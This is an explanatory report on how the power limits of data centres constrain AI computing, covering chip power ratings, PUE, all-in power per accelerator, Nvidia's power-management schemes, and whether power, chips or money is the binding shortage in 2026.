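# Performance per watt as the limit on AI computing, and how it shapes the choice of hardware

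## Power, accelerators and inference in brief

Performance per watt is the amount of useful computing a machine does each second for each watt of electrical power it draws. It can determine how much work a data centre running AI models does, because the site can draw only a limited amount of power and its chips must fit within that limit. According to Nvidia's product page for its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, a 100-megawatt (MW) site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips. The same site would hold a different number of another maker's chips, and each would do a different amount of work, so an operator can't choose between them on the count alone.

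Companies now describe AI capacity in megawatts as readily as in chips or dollars. At the start of December 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 MW of Jalapeño, a chip of its own design, in a data centre it leases from SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese group SoftBank. OpenAI had already signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy for a 10-gigawatt (10,000 MW) campus in southern Ohio. Nvidia is to be the exclusive chip supplier for that campus and will back the financing of the first 5 gigawatts, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. OpenAI may therefore use its own chips for some of the capacity it leases from SB Energy and Nvidia's for some of the rest.

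### Watts and joules

Power is the rate at which energy is used, and one watt is one joule per second. A chip that draws 700 watts uses 700 joules every second, or 16.8 kilowatt-hours over a day. A kilowatt-hour is the energy used by drawing 1,000 watts for an hour, which is 3.6 million joules.

The time a site takes to deliver a given amount of energy depends on its power. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A 100-megawatt site could deliver that much energy in about 13 hours, while a 1-megawatt site would need about 54 days.

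A site is limited by power rather than total energy because the lines, transformers and switchgear between the grid and the chips can each carry only so much at once. Nearly all the electricity that reaches the chips turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove as fast as it appears. Capacity left unused overnight mostly can't be made up the next day. A transformer that ran at half load for twelve hours can't run at one and a half times full load for the next twelve, although batteries help a little. Short peaks also matter because thousands of chips working on one job tend to start and stop together. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet for Vera Rubin describes capacitors in each rack that smooth these swings.

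An operator pays for energy in kilowatt-hours, but a site's limit is on power, measured in megawatts. A watt is a joule per second, so work per second per watt equals work per joule. A site already at its power limit can therefore raise its output only by getting more work from each joule.

### The chip and what sits around it

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It gives up much of the flexibility of an ordinary processor (a CPU) to do a great deal of this arithmetic in parallel. Google's TPU v2 of 2017 is a simple example. Each of its matrix units is a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers and adders that performs 32,768 operations per clock cycle (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). GPUs, which began as graphics chips, also do this arithmetic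 in parallel, but they use a larger number of smaller cores.

Each accelerator has a rated chip power, or TDP (thermal design power), which is how much power its maker says an operator must provide, with cooling to match. A chip often draws less. OpenAI, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), rates Jalapeño at 700 watts but measured a sustained draw of 550 watts or less on the workloads it tested, so at least a fifth of the rating went unused. Comparisons between chips still tend to use ratings, because makers publish them and measured draws are harder to find. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, ServeTheHome reported, OpenAI compared its 700 watts with 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for both Nvidia's GB300 and AMD's MI355X. Such comparisons are unfair if one maker leaves more headroom than another, because its chip then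 looks worse than it is.

The rating covers the package, which holds the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. The package of Google's Ironwood has two processor dies and eight such stacks. Nothing in it works alone:

- Host processors feed the accelerators data and instructions. A Vera Rubin rack has 36 CPUs for its 72 GPUs, and Google uses one host for every four TPUs, or 2,304 hosts in a full Ironwood system of 9,216 chips.
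- Network links join the accelerators, first within a rack and then between racks, because the largest models don't fit in the memory of one chip.
- Cooling takes the heat away. Google moved from air to liquid with its TPU v3 in 2018, and Nvidia cools the Vera Rubin rack entirely with liquid, which can enter at 45°C. Water that warm needs no chilling in many climates, and the power saved can go to computing.

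All of this counts toward the site's power limit. Nvidia's 40,000 chips in 100 MW work out to 2,500 watts per chip, compared with the 1,800 watts per GPU that Nvidia assumes for a smaller, four-GPU version of the same hardware.

### Training and inference

A language model handles text as tokens, fragments that average a little less than an English word. The model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running the model over huge amounts of text and adjusting them after each error. This is a long batch job that runs on many chips in lockstep. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several 8,960-TPU systems in more than one data centre.

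Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The weights stay fixed, and the work arrives in small pieces at unpredictable times while a person or program waits for the result. The difference between training and inference affects what hardware an operator can buy. Nvidia's Rubin runs both, whereas OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference alone, as SiliconANGLE noted in *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026).

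### Prefill and decode

The system handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all those before it. Prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the hardware does arithmetic, and decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers travel from the HBM to the arithmetic units.

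The difference comes from how many times the chip uses each weight after fetching it. In prefill, it applies the weight to every token of the prompt, perhaps thousands of times. In decode for a single user, it applies the weight to one token and has to fetch it again for the next.

Patel and Singh make this exact with the roofline model, a standard formula in computer architecture:

attainable speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

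Here *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic speed in operations per second, *B* is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and *I* is the number of operations the job performs for each byte it fetches. Memory can supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy only when *I* is at or above the crossover point, *P*/*B*.

Google lists Ironwood's peak at 2,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and its bandwidth at 7.3 trillion bytes per second, which puts the crossover near 316 operations per byte. When the chip decodes for one user, it does one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte weight, or one operation per byte, so its arithmetic units are busy about a third of one percent of the time. A prompt of 4,000 tokens brings prefill to roughly 4,000 operations per byte, well above the crossover.

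Decode has a second burden. So as not to recompute everything for every new token, the system stores intermediate results for each token so far, in what engineers call the key-value (KV) cache. With 16-bit numbers its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

where the first 2 stands for a key and a value, the last for the two bytes of each number, and the heads are the parallel units that relate tokens to one another. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the cache takes 1.3 gigabytes (GB) at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000, against 140 GB for the weights. The chip reads all of it again at every step, so long conversations slow decode down even when the model itself is small.

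Some operators give each phase its own pool of chips, which is called disaggregated serving. They do this because the phases strain different parts of a chip, and because prefill for a new prompt interrupts answers already being generated.

### Batching

Serving many users together keeps the arithmetic units from sitting idle. If 32 people are waiting for their next token, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it 32 times. But each user still needs a separate KV cache, and the chip has to read all of them.

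This example shows the effect for Llama 3 70B on a single Ironwood chip, with about 4,000 tokens of context per user. It assumes that only reading memory takes time. The speeds below are upper limits calculated from the specifications, and a real system would be slower.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 GB | 52 | 52 |
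| 8 | 151 GB | 48 | about 390 |
| 32 | 183 GB | 40 | about 1,280 |

With 32 users, each loses a little under a quarter of the speed, and total output rises about 25-fold. Beyond that, the trade-off worsens. At just under 50 users the caches fill the chip's memory, and with longer contexts it takes fewer users to fill it. With shorter contexts and very large batches, arithmetic becomes the limit for much of the work, and adding users then slows everyone down without raising total output much.

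Serving a model involves a trade-off between interactivity, the number of tokens per second that one user receives, and throughput, the number that the system produces for all users. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares this to the choice between a race car, which carries one passenger quickly at great expense, and a city bus, which stops often but spreads its cost over many riders. A live voice assistant needs high interactivity, while a simple question-and-answer chatbot can work with less. Among the companies selling access to the open model DeepSeek R1 in early 2026, those in the middle of the range delivered around 35 tokens per second per user, according to Patel and colleagues.

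A chip has no single inference speed. InferenceX, an open-source benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests each system at many settings and plots a curve of throughput against interactivity. One chip can outperform another at some points on the curve and fall behind at others. A chipmaker that quotes a single point has usually had some freedom to choose it.

### Commercial and custom chips

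Nvidia and AMD sell commercial chips, which any company can buy. A custom chip is one that a company designs mainly for its own use, usually with a partner that turns the design into something a factory can make. Broadcom was that partner for Google's TPUs and for Jalapeño, which OpenAI unveiled in 2026. For Jalapeño, Broadcom also supplied networking, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on boards, racks and systems (OpenAI, 2026).

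Amazon and Microsoft also have their own chip designs, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). But buyers still use commercial chipmakers. GPUs bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue, by an estimate Patel and Singh cite, and OpenAI still uses chips from Nvidia and AMD, among others.

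Nvidia names each generation of GPU after a scientist and puts the name or initial of the accompanying CPU first. GB200 pairs Blackwell GPUs with a Grace CPU, and Vera Rubin pairs Rubin GPUs with a Vera CPU. The ending NVL72 means that one rack links 72 GPUs closely enough to work as a single large machine.

| Hardware | Maker and kind | Date | Rated power per chip | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
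| Hopper (H100) | Nvidia, commercial | 2022 | 700 W | The usual older baseline |
| Blackwell (GB200) | Nvidia, commercial | Announced 2024 | 1,200 W | First of the 72-GPU racks to recur in these comparisons |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | Nvidia, commercial | 2025 | 1,400 W | Upgraded Blackwell in the same rack format |
| MI355X | AMD, commercial | 2025 | 1,400 W | AMD's rival to Blackwell |
| TPU (Ironwood) | Google, custom | First TPU announced 2016; Ironwood released November 2025 | Google gives only relative figures | Seventh generation; up to 9,216 chips in one system |
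| Vera Rubin | Nvidia, commercial | Began shipping around August 2026 | 1,800 W in the four-GPU version | Successor to Blackwell, with the newer HBM4 memory |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI, custom | Unveiled June 2026 | 700 W | Inference only, also with HBM4 |

A chip's announcement, first samples and delivery can be months apart. In late August 2026, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that Vera Rubin systems were starting to reach customers, while Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. Nvidia listed the Vera Rubin NVL72 as shipped in its results of 17 November. OpenAI planned to begin installing Jalapeño in limited numbers by the end of the year and to install more in 2027.

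Specifications can also change during that wait. In its preliminary June datasheet, Nvidia listed a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for each Rubin GPU. Its product page for the system in full production lists 19.2, about an eighth less, and decode depends on bandwidth more than on any other specification.

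## How a power limit becomes a limit on the number of accelerators

An accelerator takes up far more of a site's power than its own rating. Some of the power from the grid goes to cooling and other equipment, and a little turns to heat before it reaches the chip. The operator also holds some in reserve and may never use it.

### From the grid connection to the chip

A site's power limit usually starts with a contract between the operator and the utility that sets a maximum draw. Engineers size the substation, transformers and switchgear to match. Cooling capacity and the design of the backup supply, which Shan and colleagues list alongside the grid connection, can set a lower limit, so a site with a 100 MW contract may be unable to run 100 MW of equipment.

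Keeping backup capacity for equipment failures reduces the usable power. Suppose four lines of 25 MW each feed the computing halls, and the operator wants the halls to keep running if one line fails. The other three must be able to carry the full load, so the halls can draw at most 75 MW even when all four lines work. An operator willing to pause some jobs during a fault can also use part of the fourth line's capacity.

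The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load during an outage until generators start. Power shelves in each rack convert it to direct current, and regulators beside the chip lower the voltage to about one volt. Each conversion loses a little power as heat.

In MUFG's chart *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), servers take 55–60% of a data centre's power, cooling takes 30–35%, storage and networking take about 3% each, and UPS losses and other power losses account for about 1% each. The Japanese bank expects sites built for Rubin-class GPUs to use more than 90% of their power for computing equipment, partly because of liquid cooling.

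Accelerators use only part of the power allotted to servers. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives Nvidia's rating for its eight-GPU H100 server as 10.2 kW. The eight GPUs account for 5.6 kW of that, at 700 watts each, and the other 4.6 kW covers the CPUs, memory, network cards and a dozen fan modules.

### Cooling and PUE

Operators measure a building's overhead by its power usage effectiveness:

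PUE = total site power / power reaching the computing equipment

At a PUE of 1.5, the site needs 1.5 watts for every watt of computing. MUFG's shares work out to a PUE of roughly 1.5 to 1.6.

Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of about 1.25 for Blackwell systems, which still rely on air for about a fifth of their cooling, and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. These are Nvidia's own figures for products it sells. A 100 MW site has 80 MW for computing at a PUE of 1.25 and about 91 MW, or 14% more, at 1.1.

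A PUE of 1.1 is possible, and SemiAnalysis' *Power usage effectiveness* describes the largest operators' new AI sites as pushing toward 1.1 and below. But PUE depends on the building as much as on the chip. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) used the same PUE for both generations in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*. They accept that Rubin could achieve a lower PUE in a custom building without chillers, but most data centres have to house a variety of systems.

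PUE can also mislead someone estimating how many chips a site can run. Operators often quote a yearly average, but a power limit applies at all times, including hot afternoons when the chillers work hardest. A site with an average PUE of 1.1 may therefore have to reserve much more for cooling and other overhead than the 9% of its power that this average implies. PUE also counts all power used inside a server as computing, which Newkirk and colleagues point out includes the fans in an H100 server. An operator who replaced those fans with pumps outside the rack could lower the site's total power use but raise its PUE.

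Nvidia also makes the broader claim that the largest sites can lose up to 40% of their power before it reaches computing. In its description of MaxLPS, a package of power-management software and site design, Nvidia breaks down a 40 MW loss at a 100 MW site. Facility overhead takes 20 MW, which matches a PUE of 1.25, and losses in the racks take 10 MW. The other 10 MW is lost when jobs fail, restart or save their progress, which Nvidia calls operational inefficiency.

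That last 10 MW lowers output but not the number of chips that fit, because a chip waiting for a job to restart still takes up its share of the site's power. Excluding that 10 MW, Nvidia's budget implies a 30% loss in the number of chips. Nvidia sells the product meant to recover the lost power, and it describes the budget as one representative case.

### How many GB300s fit in 100 MW

All-in power per accelerator combines these overheads in one number. It covers the chip, its share of the host processors, network and storage, and the cooling and losses that go with all of them. The number of chips a site can hold is then

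number of accelerators = site power / all-in power per accelerator

Nvidia's GB300 has a rated chip power of 1.4 kW. At that rating, a 100 MW site could run about 71,400 chips, but it would have no power left to cool or connect them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports an all-in figure of 2.55 kW per chip, from an appendix to the results OpenAI presented at Hot Chips. At 2.55 kW, the site could run about 39,200 chips, a little over half as many.

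Another estimate, from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, is 2.12 kW per GB300, including the host CPU, network cards and a share of the cooling. The research organisation Epoch AI multiplies rated chip power by 2.5, which gives 3.5 kW for a GB300. It used the same rule to estimate that all the AI chips sold by major makers as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts.

| Basis | Power per GB300 | Multiple of rating | Chips in 100 MW |
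|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power alone | 1.40 kW | 1.0 | about 71,400 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2.12 kW | 1.5 | about 47,200 |
| Tom's Hardware, from OpenAI's appendix | 2.55 kW | 1.8 | about 39,200 |
| Epoch AI's multiplier | 3.50 kW | 2.5 | about 28,600 |

The highest all-in estimate is 65% above the lowest, a large gap for hardware already on sale. The estimates probably differ mostly because they include different things.

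Epoch AI based its multiplier of 2.5 on a data centre full of GB200 racks, so figures for the GB200 should show where it comes from. Nvidia's MaxLPS material gives a power allowance of 125 kW for a GB200 rack, or 1,736 watts for each of its 72 GPUs, which is 1.45 times the chip's 1,200-watt rating. Multiplying by Nvidia's PUE of 1.25 brings it to 2.17 kW, or 1.8 times the rating. The 2.55 kW reported for the GB300 is the same multiple of that chip's rating. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives a lower figure for the GB200, 1.87 kW, which is 1.56 times the rating.

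To reach a multiplier of 2.5, each GPU would need another 830 watts. Storage, ordinary servers and network switches outside the GPU racks could account for some of this, and spare capacity for faults and less efficient cooling for the rest. Epoch AI says its multiplier covers all the power a facility needs, including non-computing uses, but gives it as an estimate without a breakdown.

The multiplier fits older hardware better. An H100 server's rated power is 1.8 times that of the GPUs inside it, so a PUE of about 1.4 brings the total to 2.5. Epoch AI applied one multiplier to every chip in sales data going back to 2022. That multiplier may be about right for the total but too high for a new, liquid-cooled site.

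One site under construction points to the lower end of the range. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA DSX Promises More Revenue per Gigawatt* describes a 360 MW campus that Firmus is building in Batam, Indonesia, for up to 170,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is 2.12 kW per GPU, the same as SemiAnalysis' figure for the GB300. But 170,000 is a target, and the actual number depends on which GPUs Firmus installs and how well Nvidia's power management works there.

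### Provisioning for the worst case

Data centre planners have traditionally reserved enough power for every rack to draw its maximum at the same time, because if a group of racks draws more than its circuit can carry, a breaker trips and they all lose power. But most racks stay below their maximum most of the time, so part of the power reserved for them goes unused. Engineers call this stranded power.

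Newkirk and colleagues compared rated power with actual power, using readings from an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory and public data from larger training runs on similar servers. Even during heavy training, a server drew on average no more than 76% of its 10.2 kW rating, or about 7.8 kW. Estimates based on the rating were off by 27–37%, compared with about 11% for a model that the researchers fitted to the amount of arithmetic each server performed.

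A hall with 80 MW for computing would hold about 7,800 of these servers if the operator planned by their rated power. At 7.8 kW each, it would have power for about 10,300, or 32% more, with no change to the chips or the grid connection.

Host processors can also leave power unused. OpenAI puts Jalapeño's host CPUs in a separate rack. Shan and colleagues report that this rack has a power allowance of roughly 50 kW but uses 31 kW in production.

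An operator can't plan by average power alone, because the racks will sometimes draw more than the average. A chip's power can jump in a fraction of a second, so the Brookhaven instruments, which took a reading every five minutes, could have missed peaks. How much of the reserve is safe to use depends on whether the racks peak at the same time.

Suppose 100 racks each draw 100 kW on average, with a standard deviation of 10 kW, and the operator allows for peaks three standard deviations above the average. An operator who treats each rack separately must reserve 130 kW per rack, or 13 MW in total. If the racks vary independently, their ups and downs largely cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is 100 kW and 10.3 MW is enough. If they all run one training job in lockstep, their power draw rises and falls together, and the operator needs the full 13 MW.

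Sharing power between racks therefore works better for inference, where requests reach different racks at different times. For this reason, Nvidia advises operators whose sites will mostly run training at first to start with fewer racks and add more as the work shifts toward inference.

Energy storage in the racks can reduce peaks in power draw. Nvidia builds it into its GB300 and Vera Rubin racks. A lower peak lets the operator reserve less power for the whole site or fit more equipment into each rack.

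### Running chips below full power

An operator can also slow each chip down so that it uses less power. A chip's power falls faster than its speed, so running more chips at lower speed within the same power limit can raise the site's total output.

Most of the power in a busy chip goes into switching transistors on and off. To a good approximation,

dynamic power = *a* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the electrical capacitance that the chip charges and discharges, *a* is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. Slower transistors can work at a lower voltage, so an operator who reduces the frequency can usually reduce the voltage too. If both fall by 8%, dynamic power falls to 0.92³, or about 78% of what it was.

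Suppose that running at 92% speed reduces the power needed per chip to 80%. The site can then hold 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as many chips with the same power, and total output rises to 1.25 × 0.92 = 1.15 times the original.

This arithmetic overstates the gain because it assumes that everything around the chip also needs 20% less power, and the host processors and network mostly don't. Of the GB300's 2.55 kW, the chip and the overhead on its power account for 1.75 kW at a PUE of 1.25. The other 0.80 kW stays roughly the same at any chip speed. If the chip's own power falls with the cube of its speed *s*, the all-in power in kilowatts is 0.80 + 1.75*s*³. The figures in the table are calculated from this simple model for a 100 MW site, not measured.

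| Chip speed | All-in power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.55 kW | about 39,200 | 100% |
| 92% | 2.16 kW | about 46,200 | 108% |
| 80% | 1.70 kW | about 59,000 | 120% |
| 61% | 1.20 kW | about 83,300 | 130% |

At 92% speed the gain is about 8% rather than 15%. Output per megawatt peaks at about 61% speed, where the fixed 0.80 kW is twice the power the chip itself uses. Below that speed, hosts and networks use too much of the site's power for the amount of work the chips do.

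The returns also shrink well before the peak. Going from 80% speed to 61% takes 41% more chips and adds only about 8% to output. Real chips would do worse than the lower rows show, since transistors stop working reliably below a certain voltage and leak some current whether or not they switch.

During decode, slowing the chip reduces throughput by less than it does in this model, because memory bandwidth is usually the limit. An operator can slow the arithmetic units and lose few tokens per second if the memory keeps its full speed. Prefill slows almost in proportion to the arithmetic units. Nvidia's software therefore has separate power settings for memory-bound and compute-bound jobs.

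### Max-Q and MaxLPS

Max-Q is Nvidia's name for the setting at which a system does the most work per watt. MUFG lists the Rubin chip at 2,300 watts, while Shan and colleagues give 1,800 watts for its Max-Q configuration, or 78% as much. By the cube rule, a chip at 78% of full power would run at about 92% of full speed.

Nvidia says Max-Q operation allows up to 30% more GPUs at a 500 MW site within the same power. The difference between the two Rubin power ratings would alone allow 28% more, if the power used by everything else fell in proportion. Computing capacity rises by less than the number of GPUs, because each GPU runs more slowly.

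MaxLPS (maximum land, power and shell) goes further. Its software monitors each rack's power draw and shifts unused power to other racks. It also tunes the chips for each type of work, and the site design includes warm-water cooling. In Nvidia's example, a group of racks has a 540 kW budget, and fixed allowances leave 170 kW of it unused. Sharing that power makes room for one more rack.

The headline claim for MaxLPS is up to 40% more Rubin GPUs in the same power. This is a projection for a whole site, but Nvidia has also published test results for racks running inference:

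| System | Model served | Power allowance per rack | Extra racks in the same power | Gain in performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | Kimi-K2.5 | 125 kW, cut to 90 kW | 39% | about 1.5 times |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | DeepSeek-R1 | 136 kW, cut to 101 kW | 35% | 1.3 to 1.4 times |

Nvidia says that throughput held steady in both tests. If so, most of the gain came from power that the racks had reserved but did not need, since slower chips would normally have lowered throughput. For the GB200, the smaller allowance explains a gain of only 1.39 times, so the rest of the 1.5-times gain must come from something else, perhaps the software tuning.

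The chips in the Vera Rubin test must also have started below their full rating, because 72 Rubin chips at 2,300 watts each need about 166 kW, more than the 136 kW Nvidia used as its baseline for the entire rack. A buyer therefore can't add the 30% from Max-Q to the 35% from this test.

Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin chips in 100 MW depends on MaxLPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach*. Those chips would fill about 556 racks, which would need 56 MW at 101 kW per rack or 76 MW at 136 kW per rack. Nvidia's budget leaves 60 MW for AI work, so only the lower figure fits. Tom's Hardware also judged that the computing speeds Nvidia quoted for this site were estimates rather than measurements.

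Futurum Group notes that the 40% is Nvidia's own figure and needs independent confirmation. The published tests cover inference on one model per system and don't show how a full site would behave if thousands of racks peaked together. The software that moves power between racks is still a developer preview, and Nvidia promises only a best-effort response to power emergencies.

Even if the numbers are right, the operator has to buy the additional GPUs. Nvidia advises operators to build in the space, cooling and network capacity for all of them from the start, even if some positions stay empty for years. Nvidia sells the GPUs, so it has an interest in persuading operators that their sites can hold more.

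## Whether power is the constraint that binds

Fitting more accelerators into each megawatt helps an operator that is short of power, but does little for one that is waiting for chips or can't raise the money to buy them. Companies and analysts disagree about which shortage mattered most in 2026. Some are describing a single company and others the whole industry, and some look one year ahead while others look five.

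### Binding constraints and shadow prices

A constraint binds when loosening it would raise output. Suppose every chip an operator runs adds to its profit, so that it wants to run as many as possible. Power, chip supply and money each set a ceiling:

number of chips running = min(*P*/*e*, *N*, *K*/*c*)

Here *P* is the site's power limit, *e* is the all-in power per accelerator, *N* is the number of chips the operator can get, *K* is the money it can raise, and *c* is the cost of installing one chip, including its share of the building. The smallest of these ceilings determines how many chips run, so its constraint binds and the others have slack.

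The shadow price of an input is the extra profit that one more unit of it would bring. If each running chip adds *v* to yearly profit, then

shadow price of power = *v*/*e* if power binds, or 0 if there is power to spare

At 2.55 kW for each GB300, a 100 MW site can run about 39,200 chips. An operator that owns 45,000 has to keep 5,800 in storage, and one more megawatt would power 392 of them. Suppose each chip brings in $20,000 a year more than it costs to run, leaving out the purchase price because the operator has already paid it. An extra megawatt is then worth about $7.8 million a year, which is the shadow price of power. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for that megawatt costs $0.7 million a year, so the operator could pay several times the usual price and still profit.

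If the operator has only 30,000 chips, the same site draws 76.5 MW. Another megawatt would be worth nothing to the operator, while another chip would bring in $20,000 a year before subtracting its purchase price.

The shadow price also depends on what the operator has already bought. If it has not yet ordered the chips, it has to subtract their cost from the $20,000, which lowers the most it would pay for a megawatt.

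### Testing for a shortage

The simplest test is to look at what sits idle. Power is the binding constraint if chips are in storage for lack of powered buildings, and chip supply is if powered buildings stand empty because the chips haven't arrived. If neither is idle and the operator still turns customers away, it has probably reached the limit of what it can or will spend.

Companies rarely publish these inventories, and idle chips can be a misleading sign of a power shortage. A large buyer always has some chips in transit. Chips may also sit idle because a shortage of electricians or cooling equipment has delayed the building meant to house them. Idle chips mostly indicate an unexpected delay, since a company that foresaw it would have ordered its chips for later delivery.

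One company can be short of power while the industry is short of chips, because power, unlike chips, mostly can't be moved between sites. Suppose company A has 50,000 chips and power for 40,000, while company B has 20,000 chips and power for 40,000. A is short of power, but together they have 70,000 chips and power for 80,000, so the two companies combined are short of chips. A could power its other 10,000 chips by renting space from B.

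Within a year, nobody can build a large substation or a chip factory, so companies have to work with what is already on order. Over several years, they can get more of almost anything at some price, so a shortage mainly raises costs. An extra megawatt is then worth buying as long as it costs less than its shadow price.

### Companies short of power

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the best-known example of chips sitting idle for lack of power in a 2025 interview on the BG2 podcast. Asked whether he agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no chance of a surplus of computing in the next two to three years, Nadella replied that power was the bigger issue (Techzine, *Satya Nadella*). He said Microsoft could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem at the time (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft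 CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*).

This meets the test for a power limit almost exactly, although Nadella didn't say how many chips were idle in that remark. He also described the shortage as one of "warm shells", meaning buildings ready for servers, with power connected. Microsoft needed finished buildings close to a power supply, so more generating capacity elsewhere on the grid would not have been enough.

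Microsoft still had trouble getting capacity on time a year later. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). She said late deliveries of capacity from other companies had held down the quarter's capital spending, which was $45.2 billion. That capacity probably includes leased data centres, but her remark doesn't show whether power, construction or chips caused the delays.

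Shan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that data-centre power limited OpenAI, while budget and floor space did not. They said this was why OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip for performance per watt. OpenAI had invited them to its labs and supplied the chip's results, so their account probably reflects the company's own.

Jouppi and colleagues at Google likewise write that performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar of total cost as a measure of hardware, because electricity for new data centres is hard to secure. They also say that an accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy. Google's emphasis on power is therefore better evidence of the shortage it expects than of the one it has now.

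Some research assumes a power shortage without testing for one. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. It then uses "speed-to-power", a measure of how fast a project can get electricity, to explain where and how developers build.

### Waiting for the grid

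The case that power is the binding constraint rests largely on the fact that a developer can build a data centre faster than a utility can connect it. *AI数据中心的核心瓶颈，真的已经从芯片转电力了？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese column on whether the bottleneck has moved from chips to power, collects second-hand figures on these delays, some of them from the bank JPMorgan and the research firm Gartner. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives shorter times for some kinds of gas plant.

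| Step | Typical time | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | 2–3 years | JPMorgan, in the Chinese column |
| Approval of a new grid connection in the main US and European markets | 24–36 months | Gartner, in the Chinese column |
| Waiting in the grid queue in many parts of the US | More than 5 years | The Chinese column |
| Delivery of a large transformer | 3–5 years, up from 24–30 months before 2020 | The Chinese column |
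| Gas-fired generation | 5–7 years | JPMorgan, in the Chinese column |
| Large combined-cycle gas turbine, from order to operation | 36–48 months | Epoch AI |
| Small simple-cycle gas turbine, from order to operation | 18–24 months | Epoch AI |
| Nuclear generation | More than 10 years | JPMorgan, in the Chinese column |

The two figures for the grid differ about twofold. They may cover different regions, and getting approval is only part of getting connected. JPMorgan's five to seven years for gas may likewise include permits and the wait caused by a manufacturer's backlog. Even the shorter times are long compared with the life of a chip generation.

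Shortages of transformers and switchgear can delay a site that already has chips and a grid contract. 极客慢生活 cites an unnamed organisation's estimate that these shortages could postpone more than half of the US data-centre capacity under construction or planned.

Gartner expects the worst of the problem to come later. According to the Chinese column, it forecasts that 40% of AI data centres will face power constraints by 2027, which would leave most of them with enough power that year. According to a Gartner report described in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026), access to power, rather than silicon, might be the limit by 2030.

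### On-site generation and the price of power

An operator that can't wait for the grid can generate its own electricity. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power, because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Shan and colleagues give the example of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, which relies heavily on power generated on site while its grid connection lags far behind.

According to Epoch AI, xAI rented gas turbines before its sites had a grid connection, installed some before it had permits, and imported a gas plant from overseas. Other companies also use gas at very large sites, including OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, and Meta at its Hyperion project.

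Small turbines derived from jet engines can be running within two years, but in a handful of cases cited by Epoch AI they cost over 50% more than larger combined-cycle turbines. Still, power is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the chips cost roughly ten times as much. If chips cost 10 units and power costs 1, tripling the price of power raises their combined cost from 11 to 13, or by 18%.

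If the price of electricity tripled from $80 per megawatt-hour, the operator with 5,800 idle chips would spend about $1.4 million more a year on each megawatt. That is far less than the shadow price of $7.8 million, so the operator would readily pay it. An operator with thinner margins, or one that had not yet bought its chips, might not.

Epoch AI concludes that power will add months, not years, to construction times. The essay estimates that AI in the US might need 100 GW by 2030 if demand grows aggressively, and looks for ways to supply it:

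- Gas: two of the three largest turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens, plan to produce over 200 GW of turbines between them by 2030. In 2024, US customers accounted for about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens'.
- Solar: at 2024's pace, the US would install 200 GW in five years. Epoch AI divides this by five, to 40 GW, to allow for how much of it data centres could really use.
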